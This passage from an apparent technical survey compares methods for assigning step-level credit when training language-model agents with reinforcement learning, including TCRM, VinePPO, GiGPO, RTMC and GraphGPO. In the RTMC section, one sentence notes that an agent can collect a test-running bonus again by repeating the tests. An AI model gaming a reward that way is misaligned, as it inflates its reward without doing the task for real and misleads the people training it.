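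L_ahead pulls every earlier score towards the final score, while L_smooth pulls each score towards the next one. The stop-gradient, written "stop", treats the later score as a fixed number during the update, so neither term can directly pull the later, better-informed score towards the earlier one.

Both terms use standard targets from value learning. L_ahead uses a Monte Carlo target, which is the final result of the attempt, while L_smooth uses a temporal-difference target, which is the model's own next prediction. In the bug repair, where the test result can stand in for the final score, the Monte Carlo target for the prediction after turn 2 is 1, and the temporal-difference target is 0.55, the prediction after turn 3. Choosing between them involves the same tradeoff between noise and inherited error as choosing between advantage estimates.

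The squared jumps in value show roughly what L_smooth discourages. They total 0.205 for the true values over the six turns of the bug repair, and 1.0 for a predictor that stays at 0 until the end and then jumps to 1.

Small jumps don't prove that a predictor is accurate. If 40% of attempts succeed, a predictor that stays at 0.40 until the result is known jumps by 0.60 in successful attempts and by 0.40 in failed ones. Its squared jump averages 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. The squared jumps of a perfectly accurate predictor also sum to 0.24 on average, because a calibrated predictor's jumps are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the outcome.

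The training targets get rid of the lazy predictor. When the tests pass at turn 5, the attempt nearly always succeeds, so training moves the prediction after that turn towards 1. Training then moves the prediction after turn 4 towards the new prediction after turn 5, and information about the outcome passes back to the turns that mattered.

Nikulkov gives a theoretical reason for the stop-gradient. Without it, minimising the squared jumps places each prediction halfway between the previous prediction and the expected next one. With the neighbouring predictions held at their true values, the prediction after turn 2 would be (0.40 + 0.30)/2 = 0.35. The harmful turn would then lower the prediction by 0.05 instead of 0.10.

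Nikulkov writes that accuracy on complete responses falls faster without the stop-gradient as the weight on L_ahead increases, but the published figures show the reverse. At a weight of 1, accuracy was 72.8 per cent with the stop-gradient and 83.8 per cent without it. Either the labels of the two tables were swapped or the data don't support the claim.

### TC-λ

TCRM's closest relative is TC-λ, which Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, designed for classifying a text before all of it has arrived. Instead of two separate terms, TC-λ has one target that blends all the later predictions with the outcome. For a sequence of T steps, the target after step t is:

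z_t = (1 − λ)(V_{t+1} + λV_{t+2} + … + λ^{T−t−1}V_T) + λ^{T−t}R

The target is the next prediction when λ = 0 and the outcome when λ = 1. For the prediction after turn 2 of the bug repair, the later predictions are 0.55, 0.90, 1.00 and 1.00. Setting λ to 0.5 gives a target of 0.75, between the 0.55 of pure temporal-difference learning (λ = 0) and the outcome of 1. The loss is cross-entropy, which suits pass-or-fail outcomes better than squared error.

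The theoretical argument for learning from later predictions depends on different attempts passing through the same states. Maystre and colleagues analyse a chain of layers with W possible states in each, where every state leads to a random state in the next layer. For a state in the first layer, learning from the next prediction makes the average squared error W times smaller than learning from outcomes alone. This is because the state's estimate uses data from every attempt that passed through its successors, including those that started elsewhere.

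Agent transcripts never cross in this literal sense, so any benefit must come from the model treating similar histories alike. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't strictly apply to language models and rely on experiments for those.

On OHSUMED, a collection of medical abstracts sorted into up to 23 topics, accuracy after 16 tokens was 65.5 per cent with direct training on the outcome and 68.3 per cent with TC-λ. Directly trained models needed about ten times as many parameters to match TC-λ's accuracy. Maystre and colleagues also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to primary-school mathematics problems. After eight tokens, it could distinguish solutions that would turn out correct from those that wouldn't almost 70 per cent of the time. Discarding the less promising half after ten tokens gave the same final accuracy with 23 to 33 per cent fewer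 tokens.

### How well the intermediate predictions work

Nikulkov compared both methods with ordinary reward-model training on a set of 80,000 preference pairs. The main measure was how often the model picked the preferred response after reading only the first half of each, in per cent:

| Base model | Ordinary training | TC-λ | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 62.0 | 74.3 |
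| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 71.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1 | 86.3 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 | Not tested | 88.9 |

With the largest model, accuracy on complete responses was almost the same for ordinary training (93.5 per cent) and TCRM (93.6). The paper's summary reports an improvement from 50 to 88.9 per cent, but the 32-billion-parameter baseline scored 60.1. TC-λ may be somewhat better than the table suggests, since Nikulkov adapted it to preference pairs and used only one value of λ, 0.95. Implicit process reward models, which derive step scores from a model's own probabilities, did better than TCRM at the smallest model sizes and worse at the largest.

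A model can predict halfway through a response whether it will be preferred, without identifying which sentence determined the preference. For example, if preferred responses tend to have a recognisable style, the first few lines may be enough to predict the outcome. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) raises the related concern that critics for agents may predict returns well overall but still fail to rank the alternative actions at one step reliably.

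ProcessBench is a more direct test, because the model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. An 8-billion-parameter TCRM model trained only on whether final answers were correct reached an average F1 score of 44.9, while a 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels reached 78.3. Size explains little of that gap, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scored 73.5. But other step-labelled models of about that size scored between 26.6 and 42.1, so training on poor step labels can be worse than training without them. TCRM beat the best implicit model by only 1.7 points, and a TCRM model trained on general preference data scored 23.7.

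The method is more convincing as a way to get a critic with less memory and training time. Nikulkov used one frozen TCRM model as both reward model and critic in PPO, which cut peak memory by 27 per cent and the time per training step by 19 per cent. Scores on a separate reward model stayed comparable to those of ordinary PPO. A judge preferred responses from a variant with a small trainable adapter 33.7 per cent of the time, compared with 34.3 per cent for ordinary PPO.

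The last token still receives more credit than is ideal. Nikulkov found that scores often jump at the end-of-response marker, and explains that the response could still add something wrong or useful until then. An agent's final turn could keep a share of the reward for the same reason.

### Does smoothing hide a decisive step?

Some turns settle the outcome. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file it needs, its chance of success may fall from 0.90 to 0 in one turn, and a good credit method should show that drop. Less dramatic cases are also common. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) points out that an agent's prospects can drop sharply after one failed search. A regulariser that penalises uneven credit seems unsuited to such transcripts.

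For the variance penalty, a simple case shows how serious this is. Suppose only one of the T steps matters. It is good half the time and bad half the time, and it completely determines whether the outcome is 1 or 0. The reward model sees each step by itself, and the other steps tell it nothing. Let g be the difference between the rewards it gives to the good and bad versions of the decisive step. Its predicted totals are then 0.5 + g/2 and 0.5 − g/2, and the loss is:

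L_K = ((1 − g)/2)² + (T/K − 1) × (g/2)²

The minimum is at g = K/T. The true difference is 1, but with K = 2 and six turns the model learns a difference of only 1/3. With Ren and colleagues' setting of 64 steps out of 1,000, it learns 0.064. More data wouldn't help, because these smaller differences minimise the penalised loss.

The variance penalty can move blame away from the turn that caused a failure, because other turns usually carry some information about the outcome. After the agent deletes the file, its later turns are full of error messages, and spreading the blame over all of them gives a lower loss than putting it on the deletion. The penalty stops a final report from taking the whole reward in the same way, since it applies equally to turns that decide the outcome and turns that only reveal it. Shrinking every reward by the same factor would do little harm, because the best action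 would stay the best.

The objection applies less to temporal consistency. With a stop-gradient, enough data and a flexible enough model, training on the TCRM and TC-λ targets leads the predictions to the true probability of success, however suddenly it changes. The prediction before the deletion stays at 0.90 and the one after it goes to 0. In one of Nikulkov's examples, a response lists the Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of an 8. The TCRM score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as the later numbers turn out to be right.

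Some smoothing probably remains in practice. If an intermediate score is a true expectation of the final score, its error (the final score minus the intermediate one) should be unrelated to the intermediate score itself. Nikulkov found that the error tended to rise with the intermediate score, which means the intermediate scores didn't move far enough. Too much smoothing would produce this pattern, but so would a model that misses relevant information.

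Some evidence from agents suggests that concentrated credit can help. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) divides the reward by subtask and concentrates each part around the step that a written reflection identifies as consequential. Scores rose by 11.5 points on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments, and by 9.8 on FrozenLake. On two question-answering and research tasks, where the subtasks differed less, the gains were within noise. The method changes several things at once, so the gains can't be attributed to concentration alone, but they appeared on the tasks where uneven credit should matter most.

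### Choosing how much to smooth

No published work appears to test randomized return decomposition, TCRM or TC-λ on long agent transcripts. Ren and colleagues used robots and Atari games, Nikulkov used responses of at most 1,024 tokens, and Maystre and colleagues used ordinary documents and short mathematical solutions. Advice for a 64-turn coding agent therefore requires extrapolating far beyond these settings.

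The nearest work on agents shrinks credit by an amount that depends on the step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, start from the usual advantage for the whole transcript and let step-level credit modify it only as far as that credit is reliable. The weight is a ratio:

w = variance due to the chosen action / total variance of the estimate

If the available actions at turn 2 of the bug repair typically change the chance of success by 0.10, the variance due to the action is 0.01. The outcome of a single attempt adds noise with a variance of 0.21, so w, the weight on the step-level estimate, is only about 0.05. Averaging 84 attempts reduces the noise variance to 0.0025 and raises w to 0.80. AdaStep therefore smooths more heavily when more of the variation in outcomes comes from later luck rather than the action. Wang and colleagues report consistent improvements on ALFWorld, WebShop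 and ScienceWorld with three base models. Adapting the strength of smoothing in this way is more sensible than fixing it, though these tasks are much shorter than software repair.

For methods with a fixed strength, Nikulkov's tests on the Llama model show what to watch for:

| Terms and weights | Accuracy on full responses | Accuracy on first halves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 53.4% |
| L_smooth at 0.1 | 92.4% | 61.1% |
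| L_smooth at 3 | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| L_smooth at 10 | 87.3% | 76.7% |
| L_ahead at 0.01 | 92.7% | 77.9% |
| L_ahead at 0.1 | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| L_smooth at 0.1 and L_ahead at 0.01 | 92.5% | 84.7% |

Early predictions improve as the weight rises, then get worse. By then, accuracy on complete responses has already begun to fall. For agents, this suggests raising the weight until predictions for complete, unseen transcripts start to get worse, then lowering it slightly. The two terms together also did better than either alone at these weights.

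The weights won't carry over to agents. TCRM's extra terms are sums over tokens, so their effect roughly doubles when a response is twice as long, and would be very small for a transcript with six predictions. Maystre and colleagues average over positions instead, which is safer when lengths vary. They found the best accuracy on complete texts with λ between 0.8 and 0.98, a horizon of about 5 to 50 tokens. An agent's predictions come once per turn, so the same λ would give a horizon of 5 to 50 turns, which is longer than many whole attempts.

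The fraction of turns sampled, K/T, matters more to the variance penalty than K itself. A division that puts a reward of 1 on the last turn receives a penalty of T/K − 1, which is 3 if the sample contains a quarter of the turns and 1 if it contains half. With K fixed at 16, the penalty for this division would be 3 in a 64-turn transcript and 0 in a 16-turn one.

Temporal consistency looks like the better default for language-model agents because its ideal solution is the true value and it benefits from the whole history. The variance penalty is most useful early in training, when it can keep the reward model from relying entirely on the last turn. Gradually reducing the penalty after that could let decisive steps regain their credit, but nobody seems to have tried this on agents.

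## Estimating step values by rerunning the agent or comparing transcripts

A model fitted to logged outcomes estimates the agent's chance of success after each turn only indirectly. Monte Carlo estimation measures that chance by restarting the agent from a point in the transcript many times, letting it finish the task each time, and counting the successes. It requires no reward model, but it takes so many reruns that most methods for agents avoid it. They instead train a critic or compare attempts that happened to pass through the same point.

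### Restarting the agent and counting successes

If the agent restarts n times from a point and succeeds k times, the estimated value is k/n. A turn's credit is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. For turn 2 of the bug repair, the true values are 0.40 before and 0.30 after. The variance of a success rate is p(1 − p)/n, so with n reruns at each of the two points, the standard error of the credit is:

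SE = √((0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70)/n) = √(0.45/n)

With eight reruns per point, the estimated change has a standard error of 0.24, more than twice the true drop of 0.10. The wrong path would look like an improvement about a quarter of the time and like no change about a fifth of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 180 reruns per point. The earlier figure of 84 attempts was lower because it left out the error in estimating the starting value of 0.40.

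Large effects are easier to detect. Turn 4 raises the chance of success by 0.35, and with eight reruns per point, the estimate of that increase has a standard error of 0.21. A few reruns can therefore often find the turns that decided an attempt, but not those that slightly lowered the chance of success.

Neighbouring turns also share an estimate, so one error affects both their scores. Suppose four of the eight reruns after turn 2 happen to succeed, so the estimated value there is 0.50 instead of 0.30. If the other estimates are exact, turn 2 gets +0.10 and turn 3 gets +0.05, and the wrong path scores higher than the turn that corrected it.

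### Math-Shepherd's automatic labels

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) used reruns to label the steps of mathematical solutions, which removed the need for human annotators. A process reward model trained on these labels then supplied the rewards for PPO. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on MATH. Accuracy rose further, to 89.1 and 43.5 per cent, when the reward model was also used to choose among several answers.

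Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, describe a common labelling rule of this kind. A step gets the label 1 if any of its reruns succeeds and 0 if none does. With 16 reruns, the chance of the label 1 is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, where p is the true chance of success:

| True chance of success | Chance that the step gets the label 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 99.97% |
| 0.30 | 99.7% |
| 0.05 | 56% |

The rule can identify a step that makes success nearly impossible. But in the bug repair, turn 2 and the turn before it would almost certainly both get the label 1, because the agent often recovers from the wrong path. For agents, the fraction of successful reruns is a much better label.

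The labels also depend on which model finishes the task. A stronger model might recover from turn 2 nearly every time, which would make the wrong path look harmless. For the same reason, labels from an early version of an agent go out of date as the agent improves.

### VinePPO

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaced PPO's critic with fresh reruns throughout training. At each reasoning step, the current model writes K continuations, and their average reward is the estimated value. A step's advantage is the change in that estimate, and all tokens in the step share it. The model doesn't train on the continuations.

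The resulting gradient is unbiased even with K = 1. At turn 2 of the bug repair, one rerun from before the turn and one from after it would give a credit of +1 in 18 per cent of cases, −1 in 28 per cent and 0 in the rest, which averages −0.10. But the standard deviation would be 0.67, compared with 0.46 for GRPO's credit measured against a known baseline. It would take at least three reruns per point to bring the standard deviation below GRPO's at this turn.

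Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, and VinePPO consistently outperformed PPO and GRPO. Its iterations generally took longer, but it needed fewer of them and passed the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the total time. PPO's critic was barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps, which is a good reason to measure step values instead of relying on a critic to predict them.

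These were single written solutions, so the program could restart them from the partial text alone, with no environment to restore.

### What reruns cost for an agent

Suppose each rerun takes as many further turns as the original attempt did. Rerunning K times from the start of every turn in a T-turn transcript then takes K × T(T + 1)/2 turns:

| Transcript | Reruns per point | Turns generated | Equivalent full attempts |
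|---|---|---|---|
| 6 turns | 8 | 168 | 28 |
| 6 turns | 180 | 3,780 | 630 |
| 64 turns | 8 | 16,640 | 260 |
| 64 turns | 180 | 374,400 | 5,850 |

The computation needed to score a single transcript grows with the square of its length. Generation is already the slowest part of training an agent. In *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) measured 217 seconds per iteration for generating attempts and 74 seconds for updating the model.

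The compute used for extra reruns could also generate extra attempts instead. Averaging GRPO's credit over four attempts that contain turn 2 would have a standard error of 0.23, about the same as using eight reruns per point, which takes as much generation as 28 attempts. Ordinary attempts seldom contain the same turn, but this comparison suggests looking for ways to make them overlap.

### Attempts that branch

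One way is to generate attempts as a tree. If the agent works through three turns of the bug repair once and then continues in four different ways, the four attempts take 3 + 4 × 3 = 15 turns, instead of 24 for four separate attempts. The four outcomes also provide a baseline for turn 4, because all four continuations start from the same situation. They provide no comparison for turn 2, because all four attempts share it.

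*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) branches attempts between agent turns and compares them within and across trees. It reports better performance than independent attempts, with a smaller budget. *RTPO* (2026) also branches between turns and uses sibling branches as a local baseline. It had the best average score on four mathematics benchmarks, but this is weak evidence about its performance on long software tasks. *ASCT* (2026), like VinePPO, uses branches only to assign credit, but it estimates the values of actions by searching several steps ahead.

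*AgentRM* (2025) uses tree search to label training data for a reward model. The search returns more often to branches that look promising, which reduces the number of reruns, but the average outcome under a branch may then overstate how well the agent would do without the search.

### Learned critics and generalized advantage estimation

A critic learns from attempts the agent has already made, so it needs no reruns. ArCHer's turn-level critic (2024) is an early example for agents.

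Generalized advantage estimation turns a critic's values into advantages. Without discounting, let δₜ be the change in value at turn t. The advantage is that change plus a shrinking share of the later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With a perfect critic, the bug repair gives:

| Turn | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the issue | 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
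| 2. Wrong path | −0.10 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 3. Opens the right file | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 4. Writes the fix | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5. Runs the tests | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6. Reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 1, the advantage is the outcome minus the value before the turn. Turn 2 gets negative credit in this transcript only when λ is below about 0.28.

A low λ is risky if the critic is inaccurate. Suppose the critic fails to detect the wrong path and still predicts 0.40 after turn 2. At λ = 0, turn 2 gets no penalty and turn 3 gets +0.15 instead of +0.25. More attempts won't correct this unless the critic improves.

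### AgentPRM

AgentPRM, by Xi and colleagues, uses generalized advantage estimation to train a process reward model. A different method with the same name, by Sanjiban Choudhury in February 2025, computes its training targets from Monte Carlo reruns.

Xi and colleagues argue that a step score should capture both promise, the chance of eventual success, and progress, the change in that chance since the previous step. Turn 2 of the bug repair has a promise of 0.30 and a progress of −0.10. The loss has a term for each, where Mₜ is the model's score for turn t and Qₜ is its target:

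L = ½(Mₜ − Qₜ)² + ((Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁))²

The progress term changes which errors are penalized most. It adds no new information, since a model that matches every target makes both terms zero. If the scores at turns 1 and 2 are both 0.20 too high, the progress error is zero and the credit for turn 2 is still −0.10. Scores of 0.40 at both turns are closer to the targets but miss the drop, giving turn 2 zero credit. The progress term makes sense because credit depends on differences between scores, and removing it lowered performance in the experiments.

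Their own argument for it is less convincing. They give the example of an agent that has to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment, and say this temporarily moves it away from its goal. The agent does move away from the target page, but if it must log in to succeed, an accurate estimate of its chance of success wouldn't fall when it opens the login page.

The targets use λ = 0.95. With accurate predictions, the target for turn 2 in the successful bug repair would be 0.40 + 0.54 = 0.94, far above the true value of 0.30. This overestimate does less harm than training the agent directly on +0.54, because failed attempts supply low targets for similar turns and the reward model learns the average.

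Xi and colleagues compared this approach with Monte Carlo labels, using a search that keeps the eight highest-scoring partial attempts and expands each in eight ways:

| Task | Tokens for Monte Carlo labels, relative to AgentPRM | Score with Monte Carlo labels | Score with AgentPRM's targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1.9× | 70.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions | 2.8× | 88.3 | 89.8 |
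| GSM8K | 1.5× | 70.1 | 73.4 |

The Monte Carlo labels came from one attempt per task, with 16 reruns from each step, while AgentPRM learned from 16 separate attempts per task. The Monte Carlo model was therefore trained on fewer different attempts. If its labels followed the any-success rule that Xi and colleagues describe, they were also coarser than success rates. The comparison supports AgentPRM's recipe over this kind of labelling, but it doesn't show that critics are better than reruns in general.

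The paper's headline claim of more than eightfold efficiency refers to how many finished attempts AgentPRM needs to choose the best from, compared with other reward models, to reach the same performance. The saving in labelling the training data was smaller, at between 1.5 and 2.8 times fewer tokens. Xi and colleagues also used AgentPRM's scores in PPO on BabyAI and TextCraft, a crafting game, where training was more stable than with the other reward models. These tasks allowed at most 20 turns.

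### GiGPO and steps from the same state

Attempts at the same task sometimes reach the same state without forced branching, such as the same page of search results in WebShop. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduced GiGPO, which finds these shared states after the attempts have finished and compares what happened next. The comparison took about half a second in an iteration of roughly six minutes.

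GiGPO calculates a step's advantage as the return following that step minus the average return of all steps taken from the same state. It can also divide this difference by the standard deviation of those returns. It then adds GRPO's advantage for the whole transcript, weighting the two equally.

Suppose five attempts at the bug repair all read the issue and reach the same state. Three then open the wrong file and two open the right one, and one attempt in each group succeeds. The average return across all five is 0.40, so opening the wrong file gets a step advantage of 1 − 0.40 = +0.60 in the successful attempt, the same as under GRPO. It gets −0.40 in each of the two failed attempts, so its average advantage is −0.07.

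GiGPO therefore improves the estimate of the value before a turn but still uses the attempt's own outcome as the estimate of the value after it. With perfect matching and no discount, it would reproduce the λ = 1 column for the bug repair. The improvement appears at later turns. For example, if two of the three attempts that reach the right file succeed, the baseline there is 0.67, and writing the fix gets +0.33 instead of +0.60.

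Discounting matters when an attempt returns to an earlier state. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a shopper opens the wrong item, goes back to the results and opens the right one. Both clicks lead to the same final reward, but the wrong click comes earlier, so its discounted return is lower.

### RTMC

Wang, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *RTMC*, also pool attempts that the agent has already made, but average the returns of identical actions:

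advantage = average return after this action from this state − average return from this state

In the five-attempt example, every turn that opened the wrong file gets 0.33 − 0.40 = −0.07, including the one in the successful attempt. That is close to the true credit of −0.10, whereas GiGPO gave +0.60.

*Back to the Definition* (2026) argues that this averaging makes no essential difference. It does leave the total unchanged, since +0.60, −0.40 and −0.40 add up to three times their average of about −0.07. But the three responses contain different words, so their gradients don't cancel exactly. *SCAD* (2026), which applies similar averaging to an agent's choice of subtasks, shows that it removes the variation in returns among attempts that made the same choice. Averaging is therefore useful, provided the actions really are the same.

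RTMC's main contribution is a way to decide that for software agents. It reduces each action to a short signature with its type, its target file and sometimes its result. Viewing a file with a dedicated tool and printing it from the command line count as the same action. The signature for viewing part of a file includes the line range, in blocks of 100, and the signature for an edit includes a short hash of the changed text. A state's signature summarises the effect of the actions so far.

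The estimates are unbiased only if states with the same signature are equivalent. Two agents may have opened the same files when only one has noticed the bug. If that agent goes on to make the right edit, the edit gets credit for the earlier insight.

Many states occur in only one attempt, and the formula gives zero for them. RTMC therefore blends each state's average with the group's success rate, which it weights as two extra attempts. For a state that occurs once, in a successful attempt, with a group success rate of 0.40, the blended value is (1 + 2 × 0.40)/3 = 0.60 and the advantage is +0.40, two-thirds of GRPO's +0.60. Blending restores a training signal, but that signal does not distinguish between turns.

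RTMC solved 52.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified on the first try, 3.2 points more than GRPO. This result is more relevant to long software tasks than the usual WebShop results. However, part of the gain came from added step-level rewards, including 0.05 for running tests after changing code. Wang and colleagues added this bonus because discounting penalised agents that checked their work. They describe it as potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, but as written it isn't, because an agent can collect the bonus again by repeating the tests.

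### HGPO

Two steps can start from the same page after very different histories. He, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* that ignoring this difference biases GiGPO's advantages. Their method, HGPO, keeps GiGPO's groups and adds narrower ones inside them, whose steps also share the previous state, the previous two states and so on. Narrower groups get more weight. With two earlier states in memory, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

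Grouping steps by more of their shared history makes comparisons fairer but leaves fewer steps in each group. On ALFWorld, 97 per cent of steps had at least one match when only the current state had to match, 54 per cent when the two previous states also had to match, and 19 per cent when the four previous states did. On WebShop, 9 per cent had a match when the current and four previous states had to match. Training only on steps with fully matching histories failed.

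He and colleagues prove bounds on the bias and variance of the weighted average, but their variance formula treats the groups' errors as independent. The groups are nested and share many returns, so averaging them reduces variance less than the formula implies.

### Graph-based credit

Cheng and colleagues' method, GraphGPO, joins all attempts at a task into one graph, with states as nodes and actions as links. It measures each state's shortest observed distance to success, even if the path combines parts of several attempts. An action that leads to a state at distance d earns:

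reward = ω^(d + 1)

Here ω is between 0 and 1. GraphGPO compares this reward with the rewards of the other actions from the same state and adds GRPO's advantage.

Suppose a failed attempt at the bug repair opens the right file straight after reading the issue, then writes a bad fix. In the successful attempt, the agent opened the wrong file four turns from the end and the right file three turns from the end. With ω = 0.9, opening the right file earns 0.66 and opening the wrong one earns 0.59. The failed attempt's good turn therefore gets a positive step advantage, whereas GiGPO would have given it a negative one. Such turns are common. Cheng and colleagues found that, early in training on ALFWorld, 22 per cent of the steps in failed attempts made progress, while 65 per cent of those in successful attempts did not.

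Distance to success is a poor substitute for the chance of success when luck plays a part. If an agent guesses a fix without reading the code and is right once in ten attempts, the graph contains a short path to success. GraphGPO would score that path higher than a longer one that works every time. Its theoretical guarantees assume a deterministic environment. Merging states that only look alike can create paths that no agent could follow.

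*RewardFlow* (2026) uses shortest distances in a similar way. *GraphHCA* (2026) instead estimates each state's success probability from the graph and credits each step with the change in the logarithm of that probability. For turns 2, 3 and 4 of the bug repair, these changes would be −0.29, +0.61 and +0.49. This avoids the preference for lucky shortcuts, but it gives more credit for finding the file than for writing the fix.

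### Results against GRPO and GiGPO

All three studies in the table used Qwen2.5 models and groups of eight attempts. The figures are success rates in per cent, and the HGPO rows are for agents with four earlier steps in memory.

| Study and model size | ALFWorld: GRPO | GiGPO | New method | WebShop: GRPO | GiGPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, 1.5B | 72.8 | 86.7 | – | 56.8 | 67.4 | – |
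| GiGPO, 7B | 77.6 | 90.8 | – | 66.1 | 75.2 | – |
| HGPO, 1.5B | 72.8 | 93.3 | 94.9 | 56.8 | 73.2 | 78.1 |
| HGPO, 7B | 78.6 | 95.6 | 96.0 | 66.1 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| GraphGPO, 1.5B | 77.9 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| GraphGPO, 7B | 83.3 | 94.3 | 95.3 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 80.3 |

GiGPO beats GRPO in every row, but its lead varies widely. For the smaller model on WebShop, the lead was 10.6 points in the original study but only 2.5 in the GraphGPO study, where GRPO scored 14.6 points higher than it had in the original. How researchers set up the baseline can therefore affect results more than the choice of method, so only comparisons within a study are reliable.

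The gains over GiGPO are small at 7 billion parameters. HGPO scored slightly lower than GiGPO on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, with 94.9 per cent against 95.2. GraphGPO did best on Sokoban, which is deterministic and has exactly recurring states. A 3-billion-parameter vision model trained with GraphGPO reached 87.0 per cent on Sokoban, compared with 76.9 for GiGPO and 67.1 for GRPO.

Replacing groups in which all attempts succeeded or all failed helped more than GraphGPO's graph did, though it requires generating more attempts. With this change, the smaller model trained with GiGPO reached 96.4 per cent on ALFWorld and 81.3 per cent on WebShop, ahead of GraphGPO without the change. GraphGPO with the change reached 98.4 and 85.7 per cent.

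### When no state repeats

ALFWorld and WebShop suit state matching unusually well because agents often return to the same room or page, especially early in training, when they go in loops. Feng and colleagues found that fewer than 35 per cent of the states on ALFWorld occurred only once.

If no state repeats after the start, GiGPO and GraphGPO fall back on GRPO's advantage for the whole transcript. RTMC's smoothing gives a scaled-down version of that advantage. HGPO's standard version doesn't include it, so by its formula every turn after the first would get zero credit.

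It is also hard to define a state for a coding agent. Full histories almost never match, while matching only on the repository's contents groups together states with different chances of success. In the bug repair, turns 1 to 3 change no files, yet the chance of success falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.55 because of what the agent has looked at and learned. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states by their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), and *SCAD* groups subtask descriptions this way. But descriptions can be similar even when the situations differ in a detail that decides the outcome.

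### Reruns, critics and comparisons

| Route | Extra reruns | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning from each point | Eight per point for a rough estimate, about 180 to measure turn 2 well | None if the environment restores exactly and the current agent does the reruns | High with few reruns |
| Learned critic | None | The critic's errors, which matter most at low λ | Low at λ = 0, high at λ = 1 |
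| Comparing attempts | None | Arises when matched states differ in ways that matter; graph distances also favour lucky shortcuts | High when few attempts share a state |

For long software tasks, a critic that scores whole turns looks like the best starting point, because it gives every turn an estimate without reruns or matching states. A few reruns are still useful for checking a large change in the critic's estimates at one turn. If the environment allows a restart, eight reruns from before the turn and eight from after it can often show whether a change of 0.35 is real. For a change of 0.10, it is usually better to use the compute for more attempts.

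## Reading step rewards from a model's own probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to any text that might come next. Researchers have found two ways to turn these probabilities into step scores without reruns or a critic. One measures how much each turn raises the probability of the correct final answer. The other compares the probabilities that two versions of a model assign to the agent's actions.

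### TRACE

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, score agents that answer questions by searching and reading documents. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before training, π_ref. After each tool call, they compute the average log-probability per token that this copy assigns to the reference answer y*, given the transcript so far, S_k:

ℓ_k = (1/|y*|) Σₜ log π_ref(y*ₜ | S_k, earlier answer tokens)

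This number is 0 when the copy is certain of the answer and negative otherwise. The remaining gap, the value and the reward for the next tool call are:

d_k = −ℓ_k + ε

V(S_k) = log(d₀ / d_k)

δ_k = V(S_{k+1}) − V(S_k) = log(d_k / d_{k+1})

The reward therefore depends on the fraction of the gap that a call closes. Moving ℓ from −5.1 to −5.0 raises the log-probability as much as moving it from −0.2 to −0.1, but the second move closes half of the remaining gap. With ε at 0.1, as in training, the rewards are 0.02 and 0.41. The offset also prevents huge rewards near certainty. Raising the probability per token from 0.99 to 0.999 gives a reward of 0.09, compared with 2.3 without the offset.

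Suppose an agent has to name the town where a composer was born, and the frozen copy initially gives the right town a probability of 0.02 per token. The agent makes three tool calls, with invented probabilities:

| Tool call | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | TRACE reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the composer | 0.10 | +0.08 | +1.61 | +0.51 |
| Opens an irrelevant page | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.69 | −0.25 |
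| Opens the biography | 0.80 | +0.75 | +2.77 | +2.26 |

The TRACE rewards add up to log(d₀/d₃) = 2.52, because the gaps in between cancel, as the intermediate probabilities do in the bug repair. A repeated search that leaves the probability unchanged earns zero. The agent loses 0.25 on the irrelevant page and regains it when it opens the biography, so extra calls can't raise the total.

This holds only for the one-step reward. A search often returns only links, and the answer becomes likely only when the agent opens one. Tao and colleagues therefore average each reward with those of the next two calls, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. In the example, the search then gets 0.72, the irrelevant page 0.86 and the biography 2.26. The search now gets some credit for the discovery it led to, but the irrelevant page gets more.

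The final advantage is GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt plus 0.2 times the turn credit, which also includes a share of the outcome for calls near the end. If the agent opens the biography but still answers wrongly, and GRPO gives the attempt −1, opening the biography gets about −0.87, so training still discourages it, but less than GRPO alone would. The effect is larger when all attempts at a question fail, because GRPO's advantage is then zero and opening the biography gets +0.45 from the turn credit alone.

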